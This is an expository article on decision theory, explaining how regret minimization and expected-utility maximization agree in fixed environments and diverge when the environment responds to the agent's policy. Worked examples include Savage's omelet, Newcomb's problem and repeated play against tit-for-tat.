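# Regret minimization and expected-utility maximization when the environment responds to the agent's decision procedure

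## Expected utility and regret, and why they agree in a fixed world

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know everything that affects the outcome. The best-known rule is to maximize expected utility, which means scoring how good each outcome would be, weighting each score by the outcome's probability, and taking the option with the highest total. Another family of rules uses regret, the difference between what an option yields and what the best available option would have yielded. The two approaches lead to the same choice in a large class of problems. They can lead to different choices when the environment reacts to the way the agent chooses, as it does when the agent faces a poker opponent, a predictor, or a market full of people who have studied its habits.

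### Acts, states and an omelet

*The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published 1954) set out much of the vocabulary. A state is a description of every relevant aspect of the world, and an act assigns a consequence to every state. In Savage's example, five good eggs are in a bowl and a sixth, possibly rotten, is beside it. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it first, or throw it away. Savage described the consequences in words, so the utilities below are invented. They assume that a six-egg omelet is worth 10 and a five-egg omelet 7, while washing a saucer or wasting a good egg lowers utility by 1.

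| Act | Egg good | Egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | 10 | 0 |
| Break into saucer | 9 | 6 |
| Throw away | 6 | 7 |

Write $u(a,s)$ for the utility of act $a$ in state $s$, and $p(s)$ for the probability of the state. Expected utility is then

$$EU(a) = \sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s).$$

If the egg has a 20 percent chance of being rotten, using the bowl has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.0. The saucer has 8.4 and throwing the egg away has 6.2, so the cook should use the saucer.

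The regret of an act in a state is its shortfall against the best act for that state:

$$R(a,s) = \max_b u(b,s) - u(a,s).$$

The cook can get at most 10 if the egg is good and 7 if it is rotten. Subtracting each utility from the highest in its column gives the regrets.

| Act | Regret, egg good | Regret, egg rotten | Expected regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | 0 | 7 | 1.4 | 7 |
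| Break into saucer | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Throw away | 4 | 0 | 3.2 | 4 |

The saucer also has the lowest expected regret.

Real choices usually come in sequences, and the agent learns things between them. Savage handled this by treating a whole plan as one decision, so "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast" is a single option with its own row in the table. Such a plan is a policy, a rule that gives the agent's action, or a probability for each action, in every situation it may meet. Savage admitted that nobody can plan even a picnic this thoroughly, but the idealization is useful because whatever holds for acts in a table also holds for policies.

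### Why the benchmark drops out

For every act in the omelet problem, expected utility and expected regret add up to 9.4. The reason takes two lines. Write $B(s)$ for the best utility available in state $s$, and suppose that $p(s)$ is the same whichever act the agent takes. Then

$$\sum_s p(s)R(a,s) = \sum_s p(s)\,[B(s)-u(a,s)]$$
$$= \sum_s p(s)B(s) - EU(a).$$

The first term of the last line does not contain $a$, so it is a constant (here 9.4), and the act with the least expected regret is the act with the highest expected utility. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), a review of decision rules for agents whose beliefs are vaguer than probabilities, gives the same identity for the special case in which the beliefs are ordinary probabilities.

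This agreement assumes that $p(s)$ does not depend on the act. If it does, the term that was constant becomes $\sum_s p(s \mid a)B(s)$, so the benchmark depends on the act too. An agent can then lower its expected regret by making it more likely that even the best act does badly. Regret minimization fails in this way in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has filled a box according to its forecast of the agent's choice.

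The equivalence also holds for agents that learn, if regret is averaged over the same prior (a probability distribution over the environments the agent might be in) that the expected-utility maximizer uses. The agent's choice of learning algorithm has no influence on which environment it is in, so the algorithm that maximizes expected reward also minimizes expected regret. Textbooks tend to present regret and expected utility as opposing schools. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, contrasts an agent that maximizes expected reward under a prior with one that minimizes regret and needs no prior. These agents differ because the second minimizes regret in the environment where it would be largest, rather than average regret under the prior.

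### Minimax regret

Savage was concerned with worst-case regret. The minimax regret rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Because it uses no probabilities, it can choose a different option from expected-utility maximization even when nothing in the world responds to the agent.

In the omelet problem, minimax regret selects the saucer, whose largest regret is 1, no matter how fresh the eggs are. Expected utility favors the bowl once the chance of a rotten egg falls below one in seven, so a cook with excellent eggs who follows minimax regret washes many saucers unnecessarily.

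Savage gives a starker example, in which someone in the early 1950s can bet at even money that internal combustion engines in American cars will not be obsolete by 1970.

| Act | Engines not obsolete | Engines obsolete |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bet | 1 | −1 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 |

Taking the bet leads to a regret of 1 if engines become obsolete, and declining it leads to a regret of 1 if they do not. Flipping a fair coin between the two lowers expected regret to one half in either state, and every other mixture has a higher worst-case expected regret. An agent following minimax regret would therefore flip a coin over an investment that Savage thought any reader would consider very sound. For someone 95 percent sure that engines would last, the bet has an expected utility of 0.9 and the coin flip has 0.45.

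Minimax regret and maximin utility, the rule that picks the option whose worst possible expected utility is highest, make the same choice only in special cases, according to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026). Savage illustrated the difference with a ladder that may be defective. Replacing it costs 1 unit. Using it gains 1 if it is sound and costs 10 if it is not. An agent who follows maximin throws the ladder away whatever the tests show, because any plan that sometimes uses it risks an expected utility below −1. Savage called maximin "ultrapessimistic", as quoted in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019). Under minimax regret, a good test can change the choice. If the test is right 99 times in 100, the plan "use the ladder if it passes" has a largest expected regret of 0.09, against 2 for always throwing the ladder away.

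Under minimax regret, however, adding an option that the cook rejects can change the choice among the others. Suppose the cook is offered a fourth option, a side bet in place of breakfast, worth 13 if the egg is rotten and 0 if it is good. The side bet's largest regret is 10. It also raises the benchmark for a rotten egg from 7 to 13, so the largest regrets of the old options become 13 for the bowl, 7 for the saucer and 6 for throwing the egg away. If the cook does not flip coins, the choice switches from the saucer to throwing the egg away. Savage, who credited the objection to Herman Chernoff, compared this to a customer who hears that the butcher has geese and so buys duck instead of chicken. Minimizing expected regret prevents such switches, because a new option raises every old option's expected regret by the same amount.

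Sources disagree about how much this matters. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) describes such reversals as very widespread when agents use regret. *Econometrics For Decision Making* defends the rule on the grounds that a unique minimax-regret choice is never dominated, meaning that no other option does at least as well in every state and better in some. This answers the objection that the rule picks bad options, but not the objection that it is inconsistent. Savage defended it more modestly, as a rule of thumb for people who cannot settle on probabilities, and considered it most attractive when the largest regret it leaves is small.

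Savage proposed the rule in 1951, in a review of a book by the statistician Abraham Wald. The economist Jürg Niehans had already put it forward in *Zur Preisbildungen bei ungewissen Erwartungen* (1948), an article on how prices form under uncertainty, and German textbooks name the rule after both men. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, traces the idea to Savage's review and the name "regret" to John Milnor in the same year. Savage preferred "loss", finding "regret" too "charged with emotion". He claimed little originality, and had taken the rule for Wald's own until Wald disowned it. Wald's rule was maximin, which coincides with the regret rule when the best act in every state yields exactly zero, and Wald regarded such problems as typical.

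### Choosing again and again

Computer scientists mostly use regret to judge a learner that chooses many times. In Orabona's opening example, an adversary picks a secret number between 0 and 1 in each round. The learner guesses it, sees the answer and pays the squared error as its loss. After $T$ rounds the total regret is the learner's summed loss minus the summed loss of the best single guess in hindsight:

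$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}(x_t-y_t)^2 - \min_x \sum_{t=1}^{T}(x-y_t)^2.$$

Here $x_t$ is the guess and $y_t$ is the adversary's number. The learner has sublinear regret if this total grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that regret per round goes to zero.

Guessing the average of the numbers so far achieves it. Orabona first considers a hypothetical learner whose guess is the average including the current number. This learner does at least as well as the best fixed guess. The real learner's guess differs from the hypothetical one by an amount that shrinks like $1/t$, because one more number barely changes a long average. The resulting extra losses add up to at most $4 + 4\ln T$ over $T$ rounds, which is about 32 after a thousand rounds and 59 after a million. The bound holds wherever the numbers come from, even if the adversary sees each guess before picking that round's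 number.

In other games, an adversary can force any deterministic learner to have high regret. Suppose there are two actions, and in each round one of them has a loss of 1 and the other a loss of 0. An adversary who knows the learner's program can predict its action and assign the loss of 1 to that action every time. Over $T$ rounds, the learner loses $T$. The two fixed actions have a combined loss of $T$, so the better one loses at most $T/2$, and the learner's regret is at least $T/2$. The learner can avoid this by randomizing, because an adversary who knows the probabilities still cannot predict the draw. In 1957, James Hannan found a randomized algorithm with vanishing average regret for repeated games, and game theorists call this property Hannan consistency.

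A learner with sublinear regret can still get low utility, because it is only guaranteed to match the average utility of the best fixed action in the long run, and that action may itself be poor.

### Three ways for an environment to respond

The standard terms for opponents describe their memory. An oblivious opponent fixes its moves in advance, while an adaptive one reacts to what the agent has done. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) ranks opponents by how many of the agent's earlier actions they remember. An oblivious opponent remembers none, and a fully adaptive one may remember them all. Opponents with short memories are common, and some are ordinary environments rather than adversaries. For example, an investor who pays a fee for every change of portfolio faces an environment with a memory of one round. *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries*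 (2018) treats this case as a fixed sequence of losses plus a charge for switching.

The opponent's memory matters because total regret evaluates an action the agent did not take against the opponent's recorded moves. This is accurate if the opponent is oblivious, because its moves don't depend on the agent's actions. An adaptive opponent would have moved differently. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argued that the usual definition of regret is then inadequate. They proposed policy regret, which uses the moves the opponent would have made if the agent had taken the other action.

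An environment can respond to the agent's policy, including the probabilities it assigns to actions, as well as to the agent's past actions. A goalkeeper who has heard from the striker's coach that the striker shoots left 70 percent of the time will dive left before the striker has taken a shot. Two strikers with identical records but different probabilities can therefore face goalkeepers who behave differently. A policy also covers situations that never arise. A country may be left in peace because it would retaliate if invaded, and so benefit from a part of its policy that it never carries out.

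An environment can also respond to the procedure that produced the policy. Two borrowers might each repay in every circumstance, one out of habit and the other because a calculation always favors repaying. Their policies are the same, so a lender who charges the second borrower more out of dislike for people who calculate is responding to the procedure. But an opponent who reads an agent's program only to work out what the agent will do is responding to the policy, because the program serves only as information about it.

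The terms "oblivious" and "adaptive" do not capture these differences. The adversary who beats the deterministic program can simulate it and write down every move before the first round. This adversary is technically oblivious, but it would have chosen different moves against a different program.

A device of Savage's can restore the equivalence, but it changes what is meant by regret. If a cook does not know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelet, Savage's advice was to build that uncertainty into the states, making four of them instead of two. A state could likewise include the environment's response function, which maps each policy the agent could have to the outcomes the environment would then produce. As long as the agent's choice of policy has no influence on which response function is the true one, the two-line proof still works with policies in place of acts. The regret in that proof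 holds the response function fixed, so the environment's moves can change with the agent's policy. A learner that computes regret from a record of past rounds instead keeps the environment's moves fixed and changes only its own. The question "what if I had chosen otherwise?" therefore has no definite answer until the agent settles which of the two to hold fixed.

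## Newcomb's problem: how minimizing regret can lower the reward

Newcomb's problem is the standard example of a decision in which the agent's best choice depends on what it holds fixed. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a clear one that contains $1,000 and a closed one that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the closed box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the closed box if it forecast one-boxing, and left that box empty if it forecast two-boxing. Suppose that the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, whichever choice the agent makes, and that the agent cares only about money.

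| Act | Closed box full | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in each column. In a dominance argument like this one, one option does better in every state, so the agent does not need to know how likely the states are. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* reinforces the argument with an imaginary friend who helped fill the boxes and will signal which choice pays more. The friend will signal "take both" whether the closed box is full or empty, so the agent already knows the advice and can follow it without the friend.

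The argument for one-boxing uses the predictor's track record. Given that the agent one-boxes, the closed box is full with probability 0.99, and the expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Given that the agent two-boxes, the expected value is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. One-boxing has the higher conditional expected value whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 percent of the time.

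*What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010) quotes Nozick's observation that nearly everyone finds the answer obvious, but people split almost evenly over what it is. Benford, who had worked with Newcomb, recalled that Newcomb would take only the closed box because he saw no point in fighting a godlike being.

### The benchmark moves with the choice

If the contents of the closed box are held fixed, two-boxing always earns $1,000 more than one-boxing, so one-boxing has a regret of $1,000 and two-boxing has none. Two-boxing therefore has lower expected regret, whatever the probabilities are, and lower worst-case regret. An agent that minimizes regret takes both boxes, even though the conditional expected value of doing so is $979,000 lower than that of one-boxing.

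The proof that regret and expected utility agree does not apply here, because a full box has probability 0.99 given one act and 0.01 given the other. With probabilities conditional on the act, expected regret is

$$\sum_s p(s\mid a)\,R(a,s) = M(a)-V(a),$$

where

$$M(a)=\sum_s p(s\mid a)\,B(s), \qquad V(a)=\sum_s p(s\mid a)\,u(a,s).$$

As before, $B(s)$ is the best utility available in state $s$. $V(a)$ is the expected utility conditional on act $a$, which philosophers call evidential expected utility. $M(a)$ is the expected benchmark, or the utility an agent taking act $a$ should expect the best option to have.

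In Newcomb's problem, the best option is worth $1,001,000 if the closed box is full and $1,000 if it is empty. A one-boxer's expected benchmark is 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000. A two-boxer's is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

| Act | Expected benchmark | Expected utility | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box | $991,000 | $990,000 | $1,000 |
| Take both boxes | $11,000 | $11,000 | $0 |

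Switching from one-boxing to two-boxing lowers the agent's expected utility by $979,000. It also lowers the benchmark by $980,000, so regret falls by $1,000, which is an improvement under the regret rule.

If the agent uses the same probability of a full box, $q$, for both acts, the expected benchmark in dollars is $1000 + 1000000q$ for each and doesn't affect the comparison, as in the omelet problem. The act with the least expected regret is then the one with the highest causal expected utility, which is computed with probabilities of states that the act cannot influence. That act is two-boxing, whose expected payoff is 1,000 dollars higher for every value of $q$. Causal expected utility and both regret calculations therefore lead to the same choice, but only the calculation with conditional probabilities counts a lower expected benchmark in an act's favor.

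An agent could instead measure regret by holding fixed how the predictor responds and letting the contents of the box vary with the choice. One-boxing is then the best option, with an expected value of $990,000, and two-boxing has a regret of $979,000. Because both options are compared with the same $990,000, this measure ranks them by their conditional expected values.

Wolpert and Benford trace the disagreement to a similar difference in what each side takes as given. In the one-boxer's game, the predictor's accuracy is fixed and the agent sets the probability of each choice. In the two-boxer's game, the probability of each prediction is fixed and the agent chooses independently of it. They prove that the two games are incompatible. For instance, an agent that two-boxes with probability 3/4 whatever the prediction was cannot be facing a predictor that is always right. They regard this as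 resolving the paradox. Their analysis explains how careful people can reach opposite answers, but someone facing the boxes would still have to decide which game to reason with.

### Least regret when no option dominates

Two-boxing is better in both states of Newcomb's problem, so the case doesn't show whether the regret rule is itself faulty or just gives the same answer as a sound dominance argument. Wedgwood's *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem* describes a variant in which neither option dominates. The agent must take one of two boxes, Left or Right, after an almost infallible predictor has filled them.

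| Act | Predictor forecast Left | Predictor forecast Right |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | $100 | $1,000 |
| Take Right | $120 | $500 |

An agent that takes Left can expect $100 and a regret of $20, while one that takes Right can expect $500 and a regret of $500. An agent that minimizes regret using conditional probabilities therefore takes Left and gives up $400. Causal expected utility also favors Left, unless the agent is more than about 96 percent sure that the predictor forecast Left.

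Wedgwood accepts this choice, and considers taking Right a way of giving oneself good news about boxes that have already been filled. Many of the philosophers Wedgwood asked disagreed. But Wedgwood does not endorse minimizing regret in general, because it gives an option no credit for being much better than the alternatives. For two options, Wedgwood instead proposes a rule that compares each with the midpoint between them. This rule still uses probabilities conditional on the act, and it also selects two-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

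*Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory*, a critique of Wedgwood's proposal, gives an example that is harder to accept. The agent can press a red button, a green button or neither, and is confident that a duplicate in another room will do the same.

| Agent's act | Twin presses red | Twin presses green | Twin presses neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press red | $5 | $30 | $200 |
| Press green | $55 | $0 | $40 |
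| Press neither | $60 | $60 | $60 |

Pressing neither button pays $60 for certain. It also has the largest expected regret, $140, because if the twin also presses neither, the agent could have received $200 by pressing red. Pressing green has an expected regret of $60 and pressing red has $55, so an agent minimizing regret presses red and collects $5.

If the agent instead lost $5 when both twins pressed red, the regret of pressing red would rise to $65 and the rule would select green. Green pays less in every column than pressing neither. Minimizing regret with conditional probabilities can therefore select a dominated option, even though it selects the dominant one in Newcomb's problem.

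The critique targeted a rule whose benchmark is the average payoff of the options. With the original payoffs, that rule selects green. To fix this, Wedgwood discards dominated options before comparing the rest. This removes green, but red is not dominated, so an agent minimizing regret would still press red for $5.

### When the agent's probabilities set the payoffs

A predictor might respond to the probability that an agent chooses each option, rather than to the choice itself. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) analyze such a case in an appendix to *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, which is mainly about how agents with limited computing power should learn to choose. The appendix explains why they did not use regret as their standard.

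Let $p$ be the probability that the agent takes action 1. Action 1 pays $1/4 + p/2$, and action 2 pays $p/4$ more than that. Whatever $p$ is, the agent would do at least as well to take action 2, just as it would do better to take the extra box in Newcomb's problem. But a higher $p$ makes both actions pay more. The agent always receives at least the payoff of action 1, and with probability $1-p$ it receives the extra $p/4$ as well, so its expected reward is

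$$\frac14+\frac p2+\frac{p(1-p)}4.$$

The benchmark is the payoff of action 2, which is $1/4 + 3p/4$. The agent takes action 1 with probability $p$ and then gets $p/4$ less than the benchmark, so its expected regret is $p^2/4$.

| Probability of action 1 | Benchmark | Reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Reward and regret both rise as $p$ increases from 0 to 1. An agent that minimizes regret therefore never takes action 1 and receives 0.25, the lowest reward any policy can produce. An agent that always takes action 1 receives 0.75, even though it has the most regret.

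An agent that minimizes the competitive ratio, which is the benchmark divided by the reward, also avoids action 1, because the ratio rises from 1 when $p$ is 0 to 4/3 when $p$ is 1. If the problem is repeated, regret per round can go to zero only if the average of $p^2$ goes to zero. A learner with sublinear regret therefore gets an average reward that approaches 0.25, the worst possible long-run average in this environment.

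Regret can also fail to distinguish good policies from bad ones. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a variant in which both actions pay $1/4 + p/2$. Regret is then zero for every policy, but an agent that always takes action 1 earns three times as much as one that never does. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that decision theorists disagree about Newcomb's problem, but consider it undesirable for a standard of rationality to require an agent to minimize its reward.

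### "Why ain'cha rich?"

A defender of regret minimization could reply that the agent with the lower reward had worse opportunities and made better use of them. Philosophers have debated this reply for decades, mostly as a defense of causal expected utility. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis (1981) considers the taunt that one-boxers direct at two-boxers like him, "If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?" He answers that the two-boxers never had a chance at the million, because the closed box was already empty when they chose, and that leaving the clear box behind would have made them $1,000 poorer.

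Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, concluded that if a good predictor rewards predicted irrationality, then "irrationality will be richly rewarded", as Lewis quotes them. Lewis preferred "pre-rewarded", because the money is in place before the choice and the choice does not cause it to be there. The textbook chapter compares one-boxers to business-class passengers, who tend to be richer than economy passengers but did not get rich by buying the ticket.

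Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* develops this into a defense of a rule close to minimizing regret. It is a dialogue between Erica, who one-boxes, and Chloe, who two-boxes, with a predictor that is right 90 percent of the time. Over many rounds, Chloe's expected benchmark, the amount "for the taking," is $101,000 per round, and she takes all of it. Erica's is $901,000, and she leaves $1,000 behind. Chloe concludes that a rational agent should be judged by the wealth its choices create rather than the wealth it ends up with.

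Erica tests this view with two envelopes. Envelope Y always contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if the predictor forecast that the agent would take Y, and is empty otherwise. An agent that takes X gets $10 on average, while Y would have given it $20, so it squanders $10. An agent that takes Y gets $20, while X would have given it $90 on average, so it squanders $70. Chloe's rule therefore selects X, which earns half as much as Y on average. Ordinary expected regret counts the cases where the chosen envelope turns out to be better as zero instead of subtracting them. It is $18 for X and $72 for Y, so minimizing it also selects X.

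Chloe accepts the result and says that an agent can end up poor because it is rational. Her position is harder to defend here than in Newcomb's problem, where a two-boxer can point out that taking both boxes pays more whatever the predictor did. An agent that takes X can't make the same argument, because it should expect that the predictor forecast X, and in that case Y pays more.

Yudkowsky, in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, rejects separating good choices from good results. His slogan is "Rational agents should WIN", and he proposes finding out which agents end up with the most money before deciding what counts as reasonable. He also argues that the predictor does not favor irrational people, because it responds only to what they will choose, not to how they reach the choice. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, agrees, because the million depends on a prediction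 of one-boxing, and a predictor that rewarded irrationality itself would pose a very different problem.

*Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, which presents Derek Parfit's arguments against David Gauthier, describes such a predictor, a demon who scans people's brains and tortures anyone above a minimal level of rationality. People would be better off being irrational, but that would not make irrational choices rational. The demon responds to the procedure behind a choice, so a rational person would be tortured whatever they chose. By contrast, a rational person can satisfy Newcomb's predictor by being someone who will take one box.

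Two-boxers can agree that it is good to be the kind of person who one-boxes. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes, the philosopher James Joyce imagines a two-boxer, Rachel, who wishes she were more like the one-boxer Irene. Joyce sees no inconsistency, because Rachel wants Irene's options but does not endorse her choice. Yudkowsky replies that Rachel envies nothing about Irene except her choice, and that she could have made the same one. Both sides also accept that an agent that can commit to one-boxing before the prediction should do so, because the commitment would cause the predictor to fill the box. They disagree about what an agent should do if it made no commitment and the contents of the boxes are already settled.

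Greene compares the dispute to a disagreement about what to vary in a drug trial. If an experimenter holds the prediction fixed and varies the act, two-boxing adds $1,000. The experimenter could instead vary the decision theory that people use and let the predictor respond, in which case people whose theory recommends one-boxing usually get the million. Greene favors the second experiment, arguing that rationality should not be a handicap once differences in ability, belief and luck are removed.

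Maximizing evidential expected utility succeeds in that experiment but not when both boxes are transparent, so the experiment does not vindicate it. An agent that can already see what is in the boxes learns nothing more about them from its own choice. Maximizing evidential expected utility then means taking both boxes, just as maximizing causal expected utility does. The predictor foresees this and leaves the second box empty, so both kinds of agent usually get $1,000. An agent that would take only the second box, even when it can see the million inside, usually gets the million.

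Lewis argued that the dispute was a standoff, because one-boxers, unlike two-boxers, could never face a predictor that rewards the choice their own theory rejects. Suppose a reliable predictor announces that it will leave a million for anyone about to make the choice with the lower evidential expected utility. An agent who believes the announcement expects that choice to come with a million, which gives it the higher evidential expected utility, so the announcement contradicts itself. Bales (2018), in *Richness and Rationality*, also concludes that the "Why ain'cha rich?" taunt leaves the dispute unresolved. But Lewis's proof concerns what an agent expects at the moment of choice. With transparent boxes, an agent guided by evidential expected utility can foresee, before it looks, that it will probably end up poor because of what it would do after looking.

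Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, constructs a game in which evidential expected utility does worse than Gallow's causal rule. The agent sees a coin land and announces "up" or "down" to a predictor, which has not seen the coin and must guess how it landed. The predictor has already forecast what the agent would announce after heads and after tails. After heads, every theory recommends "up", which pays 40 if the predictor guesses correctly and 400 if it does not. After tails, an agent guided by evidential expected utility announces "down", expecting 44, the highest payoff available at that point. Because its announcements differ, the predictor can tell how the coin landed and also guesses correctly after heads, so the agent averages 42. Under Gallow's rule, the agent announces "up" either way, so the predictor guesses at random and the agent averages 127.

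Most of that advantage comes from the payoff of 400. The two rules differ only when the agent has seen tails, and that payoff is then irrelevant. If the 400 were any positive number below 60, the evidential agent would do better, although both agents would make the same choices as before. Weatherson concludes that defenders of evidential expected utility cannot consistently use the "why ain'cha rich?" argument against their rivals. He leaves open whether the argument can support theories that evaluate an agent's whole policy before the coin lands.

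## What regret compares with: recorded moves or the moves that would have followed

In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing has a regret of $1,000 if the contents of the closed box stay fixed, and none if the predictor's way of responding stays fixed. Regret can be measured in the same two ways when an agent plays the same opponent over many rounds. External regret, the usual measure, compares the agent's result with that of the best fixed action in hindsight, keeping the opponent's recorded moves. Policy regret instead uses the moves the opponent would have made if the agent had acted differently. In repeated play the opponent reacts to the agent's past actions, so the causal relationships are not in dispute, but the two measures can still favor opposite behavior.

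### Two formulas

Suppose the agent takes actions $a_1,\dots,a_T$, and its utility in round $t$ is $u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$, which depends on all its actions so far. The function $u_t$ includes the effect of the opponent's reactions to those actions. If the opponent chooses before the first round how to react to every possible history, then all the functions $u_t$ are fixed from the start, even though the opponent's moves will depend on what the agent does.

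External regret replaces only the current action in each round and keeps the real past:

$$R_T=\max_a\sum_{t=1}^T u_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},a)-\sum_{t=1}^T u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t).$$

Policy regret replaces the whole sequence:

$$P_T=\max_a\sum_{t=1}^T u_t(a,\dots,a)-\sum_{t=1}^T u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t).$$

If the opponent is oblivious, $u_t$ depends only on its last argument, so the formulas agree. They can differ when the opponent is adaptive, because the first sum in $R_T$ pairs the substituted action with the opponent's reactions to the actions the agent actually took.

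External regret can also be small because the agent's own actions make every alternative perform badly. Suppose that after one particular action the opponent always makes the next round as bad as possible, whatever the agent does in it. An agent that repeats this action has almost no external regret, because no alternative would have done better in any of those rounds. Arora and colleagues describe such an algorithm as "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". The benchmark falls along with the reward, as it did for the two-boxer.

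### Opponents that respond within the round

Some opponents see the agent's policy before they move. For example, a town might set a business tax of 10 or 20 percent each year, and firms then decide how much of their business to keep there. The figures below are invented and in millions.

| Tax rate | Business that stays | Revenue | Revenue at the other rate, same business |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 20 |
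| 20% | 40 | 8 | 4 |

If the town charges 10 percent, its external regret is 10 million a year, because a tax of 20 percent on the same 100 million would have raised twice as much. If it charges 20 percent, it has no external regret. A town that minimizes external regret therefore chooses the higher rate and collects 8 million a year instead of 10 million.

Stackelberg regret lets the firms' response vary with the rate. It takes its name from Heinrich von Stackelberg, an economist who studied markets in which one firm moves first. If $b(\pi)$ is the opponent's best response to policy $\pi$, and the agent uses policy $\pi_t$ in round $t$, then Stackelberg regret is

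$$\sum_{t=1}^T\Big[\max_\pi u(\pi,b(\pi))-u(\pi_t,b(\pi_t))\Big].$$

It is zero for the lower rate and 2 million a year for the higher one. A bank could use the same measure when applicants adjust to its published lending rule, as in strategic classification.

*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) treats Stackelberg regret as a special case of policy regret, in which the opponent responds only to the current policy. In a zero-sum game, where the opponent gains whatever the agent loses, the benchmark becomes the most the agent can guarantee itself. The paper's opponent responds to the policy itself, including its probabilities, so it is more like Newcomb's predictor than like an opponent that sees only past actions.

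### Playing against tit-for-tat

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

Let $x$ be the share of rounds in which the agent cooperates, and $y$ the share in which it defects after cooperating in the previous round. The agent must return to cooperation before it can switch to defection again, so the numbers of switches in the two directions differ by at most one. Apart from such end effects, the agent's rounds divide as follows.

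| Agent's previous move | Agent's move | Tit-for-tat's move | Payoff | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | $x-y$ |
| Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | 5 | $y$ |
| Defect | Cooperate | Defect | 0 | $y$ |
| Defect | Defect | Defect | 1 | $1-x-y$ |

The agent's average payoff is therefore

$$3(x-y)+5y+(1-x-y)=1+2x+y.$$

Tit-for-tat cooperated in a share $x$ of the rounds. Against those recorded moves, constant defection would have averaged $5x+(1-x)=1+4x$, which is more than the $3x$ from constant cooperation. External regret per round is therefore $1+4x$ minus the agent's average payoff, which equals $2x-y$, where $y$ is the share of rounds in which the agent defected while tit-for-tat cooperated.

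Policy regret accounts for how tit-for-tat would have responded to different moves. Constant cooperation would have earned 3 in every round, and constant defection would have earned 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round. The benchmark is therefore 3 per round, and policy regret per round is $2-2x-y$.

Every switch from cooperation to defection uses one round of each, so $y$ is at most $x$ and at most $1-x$. Per round, external regret is then at least $x$ and policy regret at least $1-x$. These add up to at least 1, so no sequence of moves can make both regrets sublinear.

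| Agent's behavior | Average payoff | External regret per round | Policy regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Alternate | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Flip a fair coin each round | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Always defect | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Against tit-for-tat, an agent with sublinear external regret must cooperate in a vanishing share of rounds, and its average payoff falls to 1. An expected-utility maximizer that knew its opponent's strategy would cooperate until the last round. Policy regret, unlike external regret, agrees with expected utility here.

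*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same game, with every payoff divided by five, to argue for a new measure of regret. It notes that if both players minimize external regret, average play can only converge to mutual defection, which gives each player a third of the payoff from mutual cooperation.

### When the two regrets conflict, and when they do not

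The conflict also arises with opponents other than tit-for-tat. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* proves that for opponents with a fixed, short memory, there are utility functions under which every sequence of actions with sublinear policy regret has linear external regret, and every sequence with sublinear external regret has linear policy regret. The simplest version has two actions, A and B. After two As in a row, playing A again gives a payoff of 1/2 and playing B gives 1. All other payoffs are 0.

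Playing A forever earns 1/2 per round, the highest long-run average any strategy can reach. But in every round the two previous actions were As, so B would have earned 1, and external regret is 1/2 per round. To remove that regret, the agent must play B almost every time the two previous actions were As. After each B, it needs two more As before it can earn anything again, so it averages at most 1/3 per round and has a policy regret of at least 1/6 per round.

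These payoffs serve no purpose except to create the conflict. The same paper reaches the opposite conclusion for two self-interested players who both run suitable learning algorithms. Each algorithm must have sublinear external regret and must also be stable, meaning that a change in the other player's last $m$ actions barely changes the algorithm's probabilities. If $S(T)$ bounds the sum of those changes over $T$ rounds, then

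$$\text{policy regret}\le c\,S(T)+\text{external regret},$$

where $c$ depends on the payoffs. Two common algorithms qualify, multiplicative weights and Exp3. Both raise the probability of actions that have done well, and both have an $S(T)$ of about $m\sqrt T$. The reason for the result is simple. If the opponent hardly reacts to the last few moves, its recorded moves are close to those it would have made.

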